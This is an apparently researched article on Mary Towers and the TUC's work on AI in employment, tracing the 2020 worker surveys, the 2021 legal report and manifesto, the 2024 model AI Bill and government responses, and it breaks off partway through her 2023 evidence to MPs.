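# Mary Towers: employment lawyer and former leader of the TUC's project on AI at work

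## Who is Mary Towers, and how did she come to lead the TUC's work on AI?

Mary Towers is a British employment lawyer who led the Trades Union Congress (TUC) project on the use of artificial intelligence to recruit and manage people. She was an employment rights policy officer at the TUC until May 2025. The project produced a report on workers' experience in 2020, followed by a legal report and a manifesto in 2021. It then produced a model law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, which the TUC published in April 2024. Towers worked on the draft with the lawyers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, according to the Industrial Law Society's notice of a talk by Allen and Towers, *The Rights, Wrongs, Risks and Regulation of AI at Work*. She also gave evidence for the TUC to a committee of MPs in 2023.

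### The TUC and the post she held

The TUC is a federation of unions, and people belong to it only through one of them. The TUC (2025) counts 47 independent unions as affiliates, which represent over five million workers. The affiliates recruit members and negotiate with employers, while the TUC does research, lobbies government, and writes guidance for union representatives ("reps"), the employees who act for the union in their own workplace.

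Each of the TUC's policy officers covers particular subjects. A May 2024 copy of the TUC staff list gives Towers's as rights at work, employment policy, and work and technology. Her colleague Matt Creagh had the same title but only the first two subjects, so technology seems to have been her share of the employment rights work.

A policy officer also speaks for the organisation. When Towers appeared before MPs, UK Parliament's *Further to consider the Bill* (2023) listed her only as a TUC policy officer, and it left out the other witnesses' names too. The "we" in her public statements usually means the TUC, so it takes some care to identify what is hers.

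### What algorithmic management means

The project's subject is algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work, such as hiring, allocating tasks, monitoring, rating or dismissing people. The TUC explained to workers in a survey that an algorithm is often a set of rules that a computer applies to make a decision. The project's first report, the TUC's *Technology managing people* (2020), credits the term "algorithmic management" to Jeremias Prassl, who used it in *Humans as a Service*, a 2018 book on the gig economy. On a gig-work platform, software does most of a manager's work, including matching workers to jobs, monitoring them, allocating ratings and imposing rewards or penalties.

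Sickness absence is a more everyday case. Many employers review an employee's record once absences pass a set level. A human manager can read the doctor's note before deciding whether a review makes sense, whereas an automated system starts the review once the number of days off reaches the trigger. One worker told the TUC that software had unfairly generated such a review, without taking account of the explanations in doctors' notes or the fact that the employer had authorised some of the absences. Another worker had been away to deal with a family emergency, and an automated system put her into a capability review, a formal procedure for deciding whether an employee can do the job. She said the process had harmed her mental health.

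The software in both stories could have been as simple as a database and a fixed threshold, though the workers' accounts do not include details of how it worked. The TUC's survey defined AI broadly enough to cover both simple and complex systems, as computers carrying out tasks that you would usually expect a human to do. In a 2023 interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, Towers said the TUC did not want to get bogged down in the exact meaning of technical terms and preferred to look at how AI was affecting workers now.

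In more elaborate cases, the data comes from surveillance. The TUC's *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, a submission to a parliamentary committee, describes how monitoring technology collects information about a worker, which can be as detailed as precise location, physical movements or an analysis of emotion. An algorithm then processes this information to produce an automatic decision about the worker, or some other outcome meant to influence how the worker behaves.

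By 2020 this had spread beyond the gig economy. In the TUC survey of workers, 25 per cent of those who answered the question had experience of technology that made or informed decisions about holidays, 22 per cent about absence management, and 14 per cent each about allocating work and timetabling shifts. Respondents often referred to a company or institution as their employer, and few appeared to be platform workers.

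These percentages do not describe the whole British workforce. Nearly 1,000 workers answered most of the questions, but the majority were union members, and the most responses came from education, public administration and health. The TUC thought the true figures were probably higher, because workers often do not know what software their employer is using. It pointed out that 89 per cent of respondents said "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether such tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge. That is fairly weak support, because workers were asked only whether this was possible, and someone with no reason to suspect anything could honestly answer "not sure".

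### From a London law firm to the TUC

The fullest account of Towers's career is a speaker profile for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She began as an employment lawyer at a London law firm, then became an in-house employment lawyer for an education trade union. She then worked as an employment law writer before moving to the TUC. The profile doesn't name the firm or the union, or give dates for any of these jobs.

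So she had already worked for a union before she joined the TUC. Her TUC profile mentions "particular experience of working for trade unions", and a biography for a TUC event says much the same. Neither explains how this prepared her for a project on AI, but presumably it helped, since the project treated AI largely as a matter of employment rights.

### When the project began, and when she took charge

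None of these profiles gives the year Towers joined the TUC, but the start of the project is easier to date. In the summer of 2020 the TUC ran two surveys on AI at work, one of workers and one of union reps. It also commissioned the polling company BritainThinks, which questioned 2,133 workers in England and Wales between 31 July and 5 August. The report on this research came out in November 2020, and the scholarly article *'Technology managing people' an urgent agenda for labour law* calls it the first output of the TUC's work on AI.

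The project must therefore have been under way by July 2020, and probably somewhat earlier, because designing the surveys would have taken time. AI was already on the TUC's agenda at the start of that year. Robin Allen wrote a paper on AI, algorithms and discrimination law for a TUC conference on 31 January 2020, and the November report cites it. It is unclear whether the project existed by then.

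ITPro's *With AI on the rise, is it time to join a union?*, a 2021 article on a technology news site, names Towers as the project's leader. On 10 May 2023, she told MPs that she had been leading it "for the past couple of years", according to Hansard (2023), the record of parliamentary proceedings. Taken literally, that means since about May 2021, half a year after the first report, but people use "a couple of years" loosely, and she could easily have meant since 2020. The dated sources do not show whether she led the project from the beginning or took it over after its first stage.

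### The union working group

One policy officer led the project, and a working group supported her. The TUC's 2020 report describes a group of around 20 legal experts and representatives of affiliated and international unions. In the press release for the report, the TUC announced a "taskforce" of trade union and legal experts, which looks like the same group. The taskforce was to develop proposals for protecting workers from "punitive" forms of performance management by AI and other new technology. Allen and Masters were to work with it on a legal report.

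The TUC planned the work in stages. It presented *Technology managing people* as the product of the first stage, which mainly looked at what was happening to workers. A legal and policy report with recommendations was due in early 2021, and a guide for union reps later that year. The TUC also planned a training programme.

The guide was intended for reps, who were also a source for the first stage. Over 100 of them answered the reps' survey, which, like the workers' survey, mixed tick-box and open questions. Some had struggled to challenge decisions made by AI. They described managers who refused to listen because they believed the technology could not be wrong, and a lack of knowledge about which algorithms were in use or how they worked. The TUC concluded that workers and unions needed technical knowledge and vocabulary before they could negotiate about these systems, and that employers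 needed to understand them better too.

### Why collective bargaining mattered to the project

The project relied on unions to carry out much of its programme through collective bargaining, in which an employer and a union negotiate pay and conditions. These negotiations can cover the terms on which the employer uses technology. Andrew Pakes, a deputy general secretary of Prospect, a union for scientific, technical and professional workers, gave MPs an example when he appeared beside Towers in 2023. Some Prospect members work alone, outdoors or in risky places, and GPS tracking lets the employer find them if they do not answer the radio or phone. According to Hansard, the union has often accepted tracking for safety in negotiations but objected to the use of the same data in performance reviews.

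Towers told ITPro in 2021 that collective bargaining was "the perfect vehicle" for putting the values in the TUC's manifesto into practice. Two years later, before the AI Safety Summit, she told the Royal Academy of Engineering what an agreement might contain. It could set up an algorithm or data committee to give workers a say in how the employer buys, develops and applies AI, and the TUC wanted a clause requiring the employer to hire an expert to assist that committee. An agreement could also give workers a right to a trial, a right to reject certain applications, and a part in assessing an algorithm's impact. As an example of success, she cited the Writers Guild of America, which had just secured a deal that she said protected writers' intellectual property and gave them control over the use of AI in creative material.

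British unions are in a weaker position than this may suggest. Caroline Lloyd, a professor at Cardiff University, pointed out in the ITPro article that most people are not union members and that many unions find it very difficult to get employers to recognise them. Even employers that recognise a union, she said, are not required to consult or negotiate over new technology. (Data protection law contains a narrower duty to consult, which Towers defended before MPs in 2023.) Lloyd contrasted this with Germany and Norway, where laws limit the surveillance of individual workers, and unions and works councils help to enforce them.

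Bargaining alone would therefore leave out a large part of the workforce, and Towers also wanted regulation. She told ITPro that it was a key factor and should set some "absolute red lines", including a ban on any discriminatory processing of data. Even so, in 2021 she chose greater support for unions, collective bargaining and consultation at work, rather than a law aimed specifically at AI, as the one change she would make to government policy.

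### Her departure in May 2025

Towers left the TUC in May 2025, according to her TUC profile. Older pages still give the post as current, including the Royal Academy of Engineering interview and an OECD profile from 2024. A 2024 copy of her TUC profile has nearly the same text as the current one, but in the present tense. She was still leading the TUC's work on AI in early 2025, according to the description of a podcast episode by Harrison, *Starmer is banking on AI*.

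Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's policy lead for technology and artificial intelligence, wrote its next large paper on the subject, *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, published in August 2025. The TUC staff list of June 2026 still shows Cantwell-Corn in that post and no longer includes Towers. No reliable source names a later post for her.

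## What did the project find and propose in 2021, and what did Robin Allen and Dee Masters contribute?

The TUC made its proposals in March 2021, in a legal report by two barristers and a manifesto of its own. Both built on research into workers' experience that it had published in November 2020.

### What workers reported in 2020

*Technology managing people* draws on the TUC's surveys, the BritainThinks poll and a review of existing literature. The surveys ran from 14 July to 14 September 2020 and received 940 responses from workers and 118 from reps. Unions circulated the surveys through websites, newsletters and emails, which helps to explain why most respondents were members. The TUC says BritainThinks weighted its poll to match the working population of England and Wales by age, gender, socioeconomic grade, working hours and job security. The poll is therefore the better guide to how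 common something was, while the surveys are more useful for their written answers to open questions.

In the TUC's survey, 17 per cent of workers had come across recruitment software that scans CVs for key words, compared with 7 per cent in the poll. Very few people in either reported facial or speech recognition during hiring, though a candidate on a video call might not notice it.

Joe Atkinson, a labour lawyer at the University of Sheffield, noted in his article on the TUC report that 27 per cent of workers surveyed had experienced screening of their communications. Only 6 per cent had experienced technology making or informing a decision to start a disciplinary process, and 3 per cent had experienced technology ending or withdrawing their work. One rep described an automated scoring system that selected people for redundancy with no human involvement at any stage.

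In the same poll, only 28 per cent of workers were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work, and 75 per cent wanted employers to be legally required to consult workers and get their agreement before introducing new monitoring. But 54 per cent were comfortable with the current level of monitoring in their own job, and 37 per cent saw a benefit in having a fair record of what happens at work. Many workers seem to have minded existing monitoring less than the prospect of technology making decisions about them. PQ Magazine's *What happens when AI manages people?* cites the TUC's finding that employers consulted only 31 per cent of workers when introducing new technology.

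These figures are old, dating from the first summer of the Covid-19 pandemic. The TUC later told a parliamentary committee that 60 per cent of workers reported monitoring in 2021, up from 53 per cent in 2020. *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), by Organise, an online platform where workers campaign together, reports on two more recent surveys of 2,000 respondents each. Workers across industries said that AI-driven efficiency targets had made their conditions worse, and complained of a lack of transparency or consultation. Organise ran the surveys after noticing a sharp rise in discussion of AI on its platform, so the respondents may have been more worried than most. Their complaints about consultation are much the same as those of 2020.

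### The two barristers

Robin Allen KC (QC at the time) and Dee Masters wrote the second publication, *Technology managing people – the legal implications*. Both are barristers at Cloisters chambers who specialise in employment, equality and human rights law. They had set up the AI Law Consultancy, and at first expected AI to matter mainly for the supply of goods, facilities and services. The pandemic helped convince them that it would significantly affect work too. In 2020 they wrote a report on AI for Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, and helped the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with its review of bias in algorithmic decisions.

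Allen and Masters completed the report on 11 February 2021, and the TUC published it on 25 March. The TUC commissioned it, but the barristers hold the copyright and the views are their own. In the executive summary, they wrote that the work would not have been possible without the TUC's AI working group, and they named Towers first among the members they thanked. They did not specify what each person had contributed.

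### The gaps they found in the law

In PoliticsHome's *Artificial intelligence poses an inhuman risk to worker rights*, an article presenting the TUC's case, Allen and Masters spoke of "huge gaps in the law". In their report, they took the more measured view that much existing law already applied to AI, but that workers often could not find out enough to use it.

The Equality Act 2010, for example, prohibits indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates indirectly when it applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it cannot show that this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. No case had yet confirmed that an algorithm or its training data could count as such a practice, but Allen and Masters were clear that both could. A court in Bologna had just found, under Italian law, that Deliveroo's system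 for ranking riders discriminated indirectly because it took no account of possible reasons for a late cancellation, such as illness or childcare.

Discrimination by an algorithm is hard to detect. Allen and Masters took an example from research on Facebook, where a neutrally worded advert for a job in science and technology was 20 per cent more likely to reach men. A woman who missed the advert for this reason might have a good claim but no obvious way of knowing it. Even if she found out, she might struggle to establish whether the bias came from the employer, the platform or whoever supplied the training data.

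Data protection law offered limited help with this. Under the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, employers had to give meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if software made it without a manager playing a real part and it had legal or similarly significant effects. Even then, a general description of the system was enough, and nobody had a right to an explanation of their own case.

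Employers also needed a lawful ground for using workers' data. They could argue that the processing was necessary for the employment contract or for their own legitimate interests, and very little case law or binding guidance limited either argument. Allen and Masters considered an employer that logs the hours and keystrokes of people working at home and photographs them by webcam every ten minutes. They thought that logging hours could in theory be necessary for the contract, but that the photographs might well be unlawful. The choice of ground mattered because workers had a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to processing based on the contract.

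### A dismissal caused by an absence system

The simplest of their four case studies concerns unfair dismissal, and it closely resembles the story of the worker whose sickness review ignored her doctors' notes. A long-standing employee has had many stress-related absences and is on a final written warning because some of them were unauthorised. Her attendance has since been excellent, and the warning is about to expire when she has one more unavoidable absence, which her GP explains in a fit note. The automated system fails to process the note correctly, and the employer invites her to a dismissal hearing. The manager believes what the system shows and dismisses her.

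The employee has the two years' continuous service that the law required in 2021 to bring an unfair dismissal claim. An employment tribunal would consider the procedure and whether dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. Allen and Masters thought the dismissal would probably be unfair because the employer relied on an unauthorised absence that never happened. She could prove the mistake fairly easily by producing the fit note. They thought the dismissal would also be unfair if the system were too opaque for anyone to understand.

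Most of this protection disappears if the facts change slightly. An employee with 18 months' service could not have brought the claim. Neither could someone with the legal status of a "worker", however long they had been in the job, and many people in the gig economy have that status. Both could rely on the data protection rule that personal data must be accurate, but they could not enforce it in an employment tribunal, which is cheaper and easier to use than the courts. Allen and Masters therefore recommended a new right, enforceable in the tribunal, not to suffer dismissal or other detriment because of inaccurate data. It would apply regardless of employment status or length of service.

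Another of their recommendations, a right to human review, would have helped in this case only if the reviewer had looked at the fit note as well as the system's record. A human had already made the decision, and she trusted the software. Allen and Masters did warn that people can accept a system's output so uncritically that the decision is in effect automated.

### The 17 recommendations

Grouped by type, the recommendations are as follows.

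| Type | Number | What Allen and Masters recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A right to a personal explanation of high-risk systems, with a register of their use; no trade deals that protect intellectual property at the expense of workers' rights |
| Discrimination | 4 | A rule that discriminatory data processing is always unlawful; a reversed burden of proof; liability for everyone in the supply chain who failed to take reasonable steps; compulsory equality audits |
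| Inaccurate data | 1 | A right not to suffer dismissal or other detriment because of it |
| Official guidance | 2 | Statutory guidance on avoiding discrimination, and on privacy and data protection |
| Human contact and rest | 3 | Rights to human review, to in-person engagement and to disconnect from work |
| Data for workers and unions | 3 | A right to data reciprocity; a data-gathering role for unions; recognition of unions as representatives in data protection claims |
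| Consultation and ethics | 2 | A duty to consult unions on high-risk systems; ethical principles for AI at work |

Many of these apply only to "high-risk" uses of AI, those that have or could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker. The wording resembles the UK GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but the barristers dropped the condition that no human be involved, so the new rules would still cover a system if a manager signed off on its decisions.

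Allen and Masters also advised the TUC on tactics. They saw an argument for a single new Act on AI, which might draw more public attention to the subject, but recommended against making it the overall strategy. They reasoned that Parliament had little time for major bills after the pandemic, existing law already gave some protection, and British employment law had always grown by adding remedies as new problems appeared. They suggested using the Employment Bill announced by the government in December 2019. The TUC still published a separate AI bill in 2024.

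### The manifesto and its red lines

The TUC issued its manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, on the same day as the legal report. The 11-page document has an introduction by Frances O'Grady, then the general secretary. The first part sets out values for employers to adopt, and the second turns them into proposals.

All 17 of the barristers' recommendations reappear in the second part, some almost word for word. They include the rights to human review and in-person engagement, the duty to consult unions, the right to disconnect and data reciprocity. The TUC's 2020 report had already listed more consultation, clearer boundaries between work and home, and union-led uses of data among its objectives. Allen and Masters gave these aims a legal form. The TUC softened two of their points, writing that unions "could" seek a data-gathering role and recognition as representatives, where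 the barristers had written "should".

The red lines came from the legal report as well. Allen and Masters proposed five limits and advised the TUC to treat them as non-negotiable:

- Employers may use AI for high-risk decisions only if employees can understand the explanation.
- They must not process the data of workers or applicants in a discriminatory way.
- Workers and their representatives should take part in deciding on the use of AI for important decisions.
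- Workers and applicants should be able to find out easily which systems are in use.
- They should have enough information to satisfy themselves that a system is accurate, lawful and fair.

The manifesto includes the same ideas among its values but does not call them red lines. Towers used the term that day in *AI must be used to benefit workers*, an article for LabourList, a news site that covers the Labour Party. She wrote on behalf of the TUC, using "we" throughout, and credited the legal proposals to recommendations by Allen and Masters and to the TUC's research.

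She also stressed that the TUC wanted more regulation only for high-risk applications, "not harmless uses of AI at work", because it did not want to inhibit innovation. The barristers' examples of harmless uses include an app that finds a delivery driver the quickest route and a diary tool that schedules meetings. But in the manifesto, the TUC wanted "high-risk" defined as broadly as possible without including uses like these.

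Some of the red lines go further than the proposed laws meant to secure them. Under one, workers should know which AI systems are in use, but the proposed register would list only the high-risk ones. Under another, in Towers's version, everyone at work should have a say in whether AI is introduced to make important decisions. The corresponding proposal is a duty to consult trade unions, which would do little for people in workplaces without one. Even where there is a union, an employer could consult it and then go ahead over its objections.

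### Data reciprocity

The most unusual proposal in the package is data reciprocity, a right for workers to collect and combine workplace data, to match the employer's use of data about them. Allen and Masters observed that this data comes from workers, while employers profit from it, for instance by streamlining their processes or training AI systems. They blamed this on unequal bargaining power and wanted data to flow in both directions.

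Their main example was pay. Large employers must publish figures on their gender pay gap, but these are too general to show whether a particular woman is paid less than a man for equal work. Workers might be able to find out if they could pool their own pay data. The barristers thought pooled data would also be useful in redundancies where the employer selects people by performance. Towers was also thinking of campaigning, and suggested in LabourList that the data could reveal patterns in who was not receiving their rights.

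In practice, workers would need unions to do most of this. Allen and Masters expected unions to train their officials and perhaps to bring in data scientists. They also reminded unions that data protection law would apply to the data they gathered.

How the right would work was less clear. The barristers suggested that an employer should be able to obtain consent to use workers' data only if it granted them a reciprocal right. But elsewhere in the report they explained that employees' consent is often not genuine, and that employers can rely on the contract or their legitimate interests instead. An employer that did so would not have to grant the reciprocal right. To be effective, data reciprocity would have to be a free-standing right, which is how the manifesto presents it.

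### Guidance for union reps

Most of the proposals needed legislation. Allen and Masters had advised the TUC to start by helping workers make full use of the protections they already had. By early 2022 the TUC had published its planned guide for reps, *When AI is the boss*, which covers how AI systems work, what they mean for workers and what unions can do about them.

The TUC project's web page, *Work and the AI Revolution*, also lists a follow-up, *People powered technology*, which prepares reps to negotiate a collective agreement with an employer on the use of digital management systems. A third, interactive guide, *Managed by Artificial Intelligence*, covers the benefits of these systems as well as the harms.

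## How did the proposals become a draft law, and what happened to it?

The TUC wrote its own Bill because the Conservative government had decided not to legislate. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI at work to existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The regulators were to apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress.

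In April the TUC called the white paper a "dismal failure". It objected that the principles had no statutory footing, and that regulators would get only vague guidance and no extra resources. Workers could not have sued an employer for ignoring the principles.

Mick Whitley, a Labour MP, sponsored a private member's bill based on the TUC's 2021 manifesto. *The AI Bill project* (2024), the TUC's paper on how its own Bill came about, acknowledges Whitley's bill as an inspiration.

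### The taskforce and Towers's part in it

On 4 September 2023 the TUC launched a taskforce to draft a law and lobby for it. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, chaired its advisory committee jointly with Gina Neff, who headed Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. Neff's centre also provided the secretariat. The committee included unions, the technology trade body techUK, the HR professional body CIPD, research institutes and MPs from several parties.

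Robin Allen and Dee Masters wrote the text with colleagues at Cloisters. The committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024, and the lawyers revised the draft after each meeting. The TUC's Executive Committee approved the final version on 5 March 2024, and the TUC published it on 18 April. The TUC stated that the policy in the Bill was its own, so the fact that techUK and the CIPD sat on the committee does not mean they endorsed it.

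Towers appears in two footnotes in *The AI Bill project*. One identifies her as the leader of the TUC's AI working group, which by then had representatives from 21 unions and could comment on the drafts in writing. The other lists her as "TUC Deputy Chair and Secretary" for the advisory committee. The TUC did not describe her duties, but they probably included running meetings and handling comments. As the officer in charge of the project, she presumably had a say in the policy too. This fits the Industrial Law Society's description of her as working on the draft with Allen and Masters. But the TUC credits the drafting to the lawyers, and the published documents do not link her to any particular clause.

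### What an employer would have to do before using a shortlisting tool

Most duties in the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) by Allen and Masters apply when an employer uses AI for a high-risk decision, which the Bill defines much as the barristers did in 2021. The Bill lists recruitment among the activities presumed to be high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. For example, if an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, the presumption applies even if a manager will interview the top ten.

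It is harder to say whether the Bill covers a simple keyword filter. In their explanatory notes, Allen and Masters exclude routine, low-impact automation, such as filtering data in a spreadsheet. But they include an absence system that automatically triggers each stage of a procedure, which may only need to check absences against a threshold. A filter that rejects applicants would probably be covered too, although the Bill's definition of AI requires a system to "infer", and an employer could argue that a keyword filter does not.

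Before using the tool, the employer must carry out a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. This covers how the tool was developed, the logic behind the rankings, the personal data it will use and how the employer will check its accuracy. The employer must also assess the risks to people's rights under equality, data protection, human rights and health and safety law, and set out measures to eliminate them. It must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months and add how the tool has affected different groups and how often a human has changed its decisions. The employer can omit details from the first assessment if providing them is not reasonably practicable. This exception could matter a great deal when a supplier keeps its methods secret.

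At least a month before first using the tool, the employer must share the assessment with workers who may be affected and discuss how to remove any adverse aspects. It must also consult the recognised union, or other employee representatives if there is no recognised union, "with a view to reaching agreement". This improves on the manifesto, which proposed a duty to consult unions only, but it gives staff no veto.

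The consultation duties are poorly suited to a shortlisting tool. Outside applicants are the people most affected, but the employer does not have to consult them. Existing staff are clearly affected only if they might apply for a vacancy.

### What an applicant could demand

Applicants get individual rights instead. They can look the tool up in a register of the employer's high-risk systems, though the employer has three months after first using the tool to list it. A rejected applicant has three months from learning of the decision to ask for a free written explanation of how it affects her personally. She has six months to ask for reconsideration by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The employer normally has 28 days to respond to either request. It may have filled the job by then, since the Bill does not require it to keep the vacancy open.

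An employer need not explain a decision if doing so is not reasonably practicable, and in that case it need not reconsider the decision either. Read literally, this exception would deprive applicants of both the right to an explanation and the right to reconsideration whenever a tool is too opaque to explain. It looks like a drafting slip, because a person can reread a CV without knowing how the software ranked it.

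If the employer fails to comply, the applicant can complain to an employment tribunal, where the employer must prove that it did what the Bill requires. The tribunal can award compensation, including for injury to feelings. Allen and Masters left the maximum award as "£xx", for the government to fill in.

### What follows if the tool discriminates

Suppose the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Under the Equality Act, someone claiming discrimination must first establish facts from which a tribunal could conclude that it happened. The Bill would remove this step where an employer relied on AI. The employer would have to prove that neither it nor the software had discriminated. The manager who relied on the rankings would not be personally liable.

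An employer that could not prove this would still have a defence if it had not created or modified the tool, had audited each stage of the tool's development for discrimination before using it, and had kept safeguards in place afterwards, including monitored steps to stop staff using the tool in a discriminatory way.

Allen and Masters illustrate the defence with an employer that buys software to put staff into project teams. The employer audits the software first and reviews its effects every year. A woman complains that she is frequently given inferior projects because of her sex, and the employer cannot explain why it happens. Her claim against the employer fails. A rejected applicant could easily end up in the same position. The Bill leaves open claims against others who helped to make the tool, but the woman would have to work out who was responsible, a difficulty Allen and Masters had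 described in 2021. The defence gives employers a strong reason to audit, but some people who may well have suffered discrimination would lose their claims against employers.

### The prohibitions and the rest of the Bill

The Bill would ban only one type of technology, emotion recognition, which infers attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. The ban would apply only to high-risk decisions that are, or might reasonably be expected to be, to a person's detriment. For example, an employer could not reject a candidate because software classified her as nervous in a video interview. The Bill's other prohibition adapts the existing ban on discrimination to AI.

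Other parts of the Bill apply to people already in work. From the first day of employment, a dismissal would be automatically unfair if the main reason for it was unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision. This would help the employee with 18 months' service in the barristers' 2021 case study, but not someone with "worker" status. Data reciprocity became a right for unions to obtain the data about their members that an employer uses for AI decisions, normally anonymised. The Bill also includes a right to disconnect.

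Allen and Masters had advised in 2021 against making a single AI Act the overall strategy. Their Bill departs from that advice less than it might seem to, because much of it amends the Equality Act and older employment laws.

### The case against the Bill, and the TUC's reply

One objection is that employers might face a "substantial (and human) administrative burden", as the law firm CMS put it in *Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?*. Limiting the duties to high-risk decisions would not reduce this burden much, because the list of presumed high-risk activities includes recruitment, pay, working hours and performance. The Bill would not take full effect until two years after becoming law, and it allows ministers to exempt employers with fewer than ten employees. Larger employers would still have to repeat their assessments every year.

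Critics can also argue that existing law is good enough. Martha Lane-Fox, a former president of the British Chambers of Commerce, told MPs in July 2026 that Britain should make better use of its existing rules before adding more, and worried about the cost to small firms. But she accepted that opaque algorithms were a problem, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

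Data protection law already gives some applicants much of what the Bill offers. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, explains the safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a manager plays a meaningful part in the shortlisting, but the Bill would.

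In its response to the white paper consultation in early 2024, the Conservative government confirmed that it had no current plans for AI legislation (Linklaters, *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*). It expected that AI would "ultimately require legislative action" once the risks were better understood (Taylor Wessing, 2024), and it issued guidance on using AI in recruitment. Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, replied that a "minimalist approach" would leave many people at risk of exploitation and discrimination (*government is still "ducking the issue" of regulating AI at work*, 2024).

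The TUC also argued that employers needed the certainty of clear rules. In 2026, Adam Cantwell-Corn, its policy lead on AI, told the Business and Trade Committee that if good practice is voluntary, employers that treat people well can be undercut by those that do not. This is a stronger reply to the complaint about cost than the point about certainty, because a legal minimum would impose the same duties on competitors.

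The TUC's polling supports only part of the Bill. In a YouGov survey reported in the TUC's *UK is "losing race against time" to regulate AI in the workplace*, 69 per cent of working adults thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technology such as AI. But 77 per cent opposed using AI to make hiring decisions, which the Bill would allow.

### Has any of it become law?

The Bill had no government backing in 2024, and Parliament has not enacted it. Labour came to power that July with a Plan to Make Work Pay, which promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives, seeking their agreement, before introducing surveillance technology at work.

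The Employment Rights Act 2025 strengthened collective bargaining rights but did not fulfil this promise. Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* states that the proposals on surveillance are "not part of" the Act. Lord Leong, answering for the government in September 2025, repeated the commitment to consultation and negotiation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025).

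On 8 July 2026 the UK government opened a consultation on regulating monitoring at work. The options range from guidance or a statutory code to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing certain monitoring technologies, according to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*. The government called existing law a "strong foundation" but accepted that employers did not always understand it or apply it consistently, and asked whether any new regulation was needed.

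A legal duty to consult would come closest to the TUC's Bill. Tribunals could enforce it with protective awards, which employees can receive when an employer fails to consult before large-scale redundancies. Allen and Masters based their union consultation clause on the same redundancy rules. But the government's proposals concern tools that use information about "workers and their activities", so the duty might not cover software that shortlists outside applicants. When the consultation closed on 30 September 2026, the TUC's Bill was still a model law.

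### How the TUC continued the work

Before he joined the TUC, Cantwell-Corn was head of campaigns and policy at Connected by Data, which was on the advisory committee. When the Bill was launched, he praised it in the TUC's press release.

In his August 2025 strategy, Cantwell-Corn asks for legislation to bring in the Bill's provisions. He highlights three: assessments before an employer uses AI, human oversight of high-risk decisions with a means of redress, and rights to data. He neither singles out nor rejects the ban on emotion recognition and the reversed burden of proof.

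Most of the strategy covers subjects outside the Bill. Cantwell-Corn wants workers to have a say in publicly funded research and in how the public sector buys technology. He cites the Legal Aid Agency, which automated the assessment of barristers' payment claims without consulting its case workers. The system's error rate was 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the case workers, and a union rep was central to identifying the problem. The strategy also covers copyright, skills and regulators' mandates. To give workers a share of the gains from AI, he proposes wider collective bargaining, higher taxes on wealth, and a third of board seats for worker directors at companies with over 250 staff.

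In its 2026 written evidence to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC again asked for legislation based on the Bill. It also wanted statutory bargaining rights extended to cover new technology.

Cantwell-Corn gave oral evidence to the same inquiry on 8 July, the day the government's consultation opened. Justin Madders, a Labour MP who had worked on the Bill, asked whether current regulation could deal with AI that filters job applicants, allocates tasks and sets pay. Cantwell-Corn said it could not. He told the Business and Trade Committee that the TUC wanted a ban on algorithmic pay in the gig economy, where platforms can offer different workers different rates for the same job. This went further than the Bill, which treats AI pay-setting as high-risk but allows it. He also raised a newer concern, that employers were asking warehouse and factory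 workers to wear cameras to collect training data for robots.

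## What did she argue in Parliament and in public?

On 10 May 2023, Towers made her fullest statement on record, giving evidence on the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill to a public bill committee, a group of MPs that examines a bill in detail. The Conservative government wanted the bill to simplify data protection law and reduce the burden on business. She appeared beside Andrew Pakes of Prospect for just over half an hour. It is her only known appearance before a parliamentary committee.

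Pakes told the MPs that he would probably have put the subject in an employment bill, "but this is the legislation we have", according to Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023). Six weeks earlier, the government had decided in its white paper not to legislate on AI at work. The TUC argued in its briefing for MPs, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, that this made workers' existing rights under the UK GDPR all the more important. Most of Towers's criticisms of the Bill match that briefing, but her example about drivers' pay and her answer on growth are not in it.

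### Impact assessments

Before an organisation carries out high-risk processing of personal data, it must assess the risks to people in a written data protection impact assessment. For example, an employer that wants software to score staff on their emails and the time they spend at their desks must first consider whether this use of their data is proportionate and how it could affect them. Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, it must also seek the views of staff or their representatives "where appropriate". Towers called the process "an absolutely key tool" for unions, because it gives workers a say while the employer is still introducing the technology.

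She described this as an obligation to consult, which is slightly stronger than the wording of Article 35. An employer can argue that consultation is not appropriate or would harm commercial interests or security. Even if it asks for views, it does not have to reach agreement.

Pakes also valued the assessments because employers must review them regularly. Many employers buy a general product, and the supplier later adds features. He gave the example of Microsoft, which introduced a productivity score that could show managers how busy their teams were, and then backed down. A single consultation at the time of purchase would not have covered that score.

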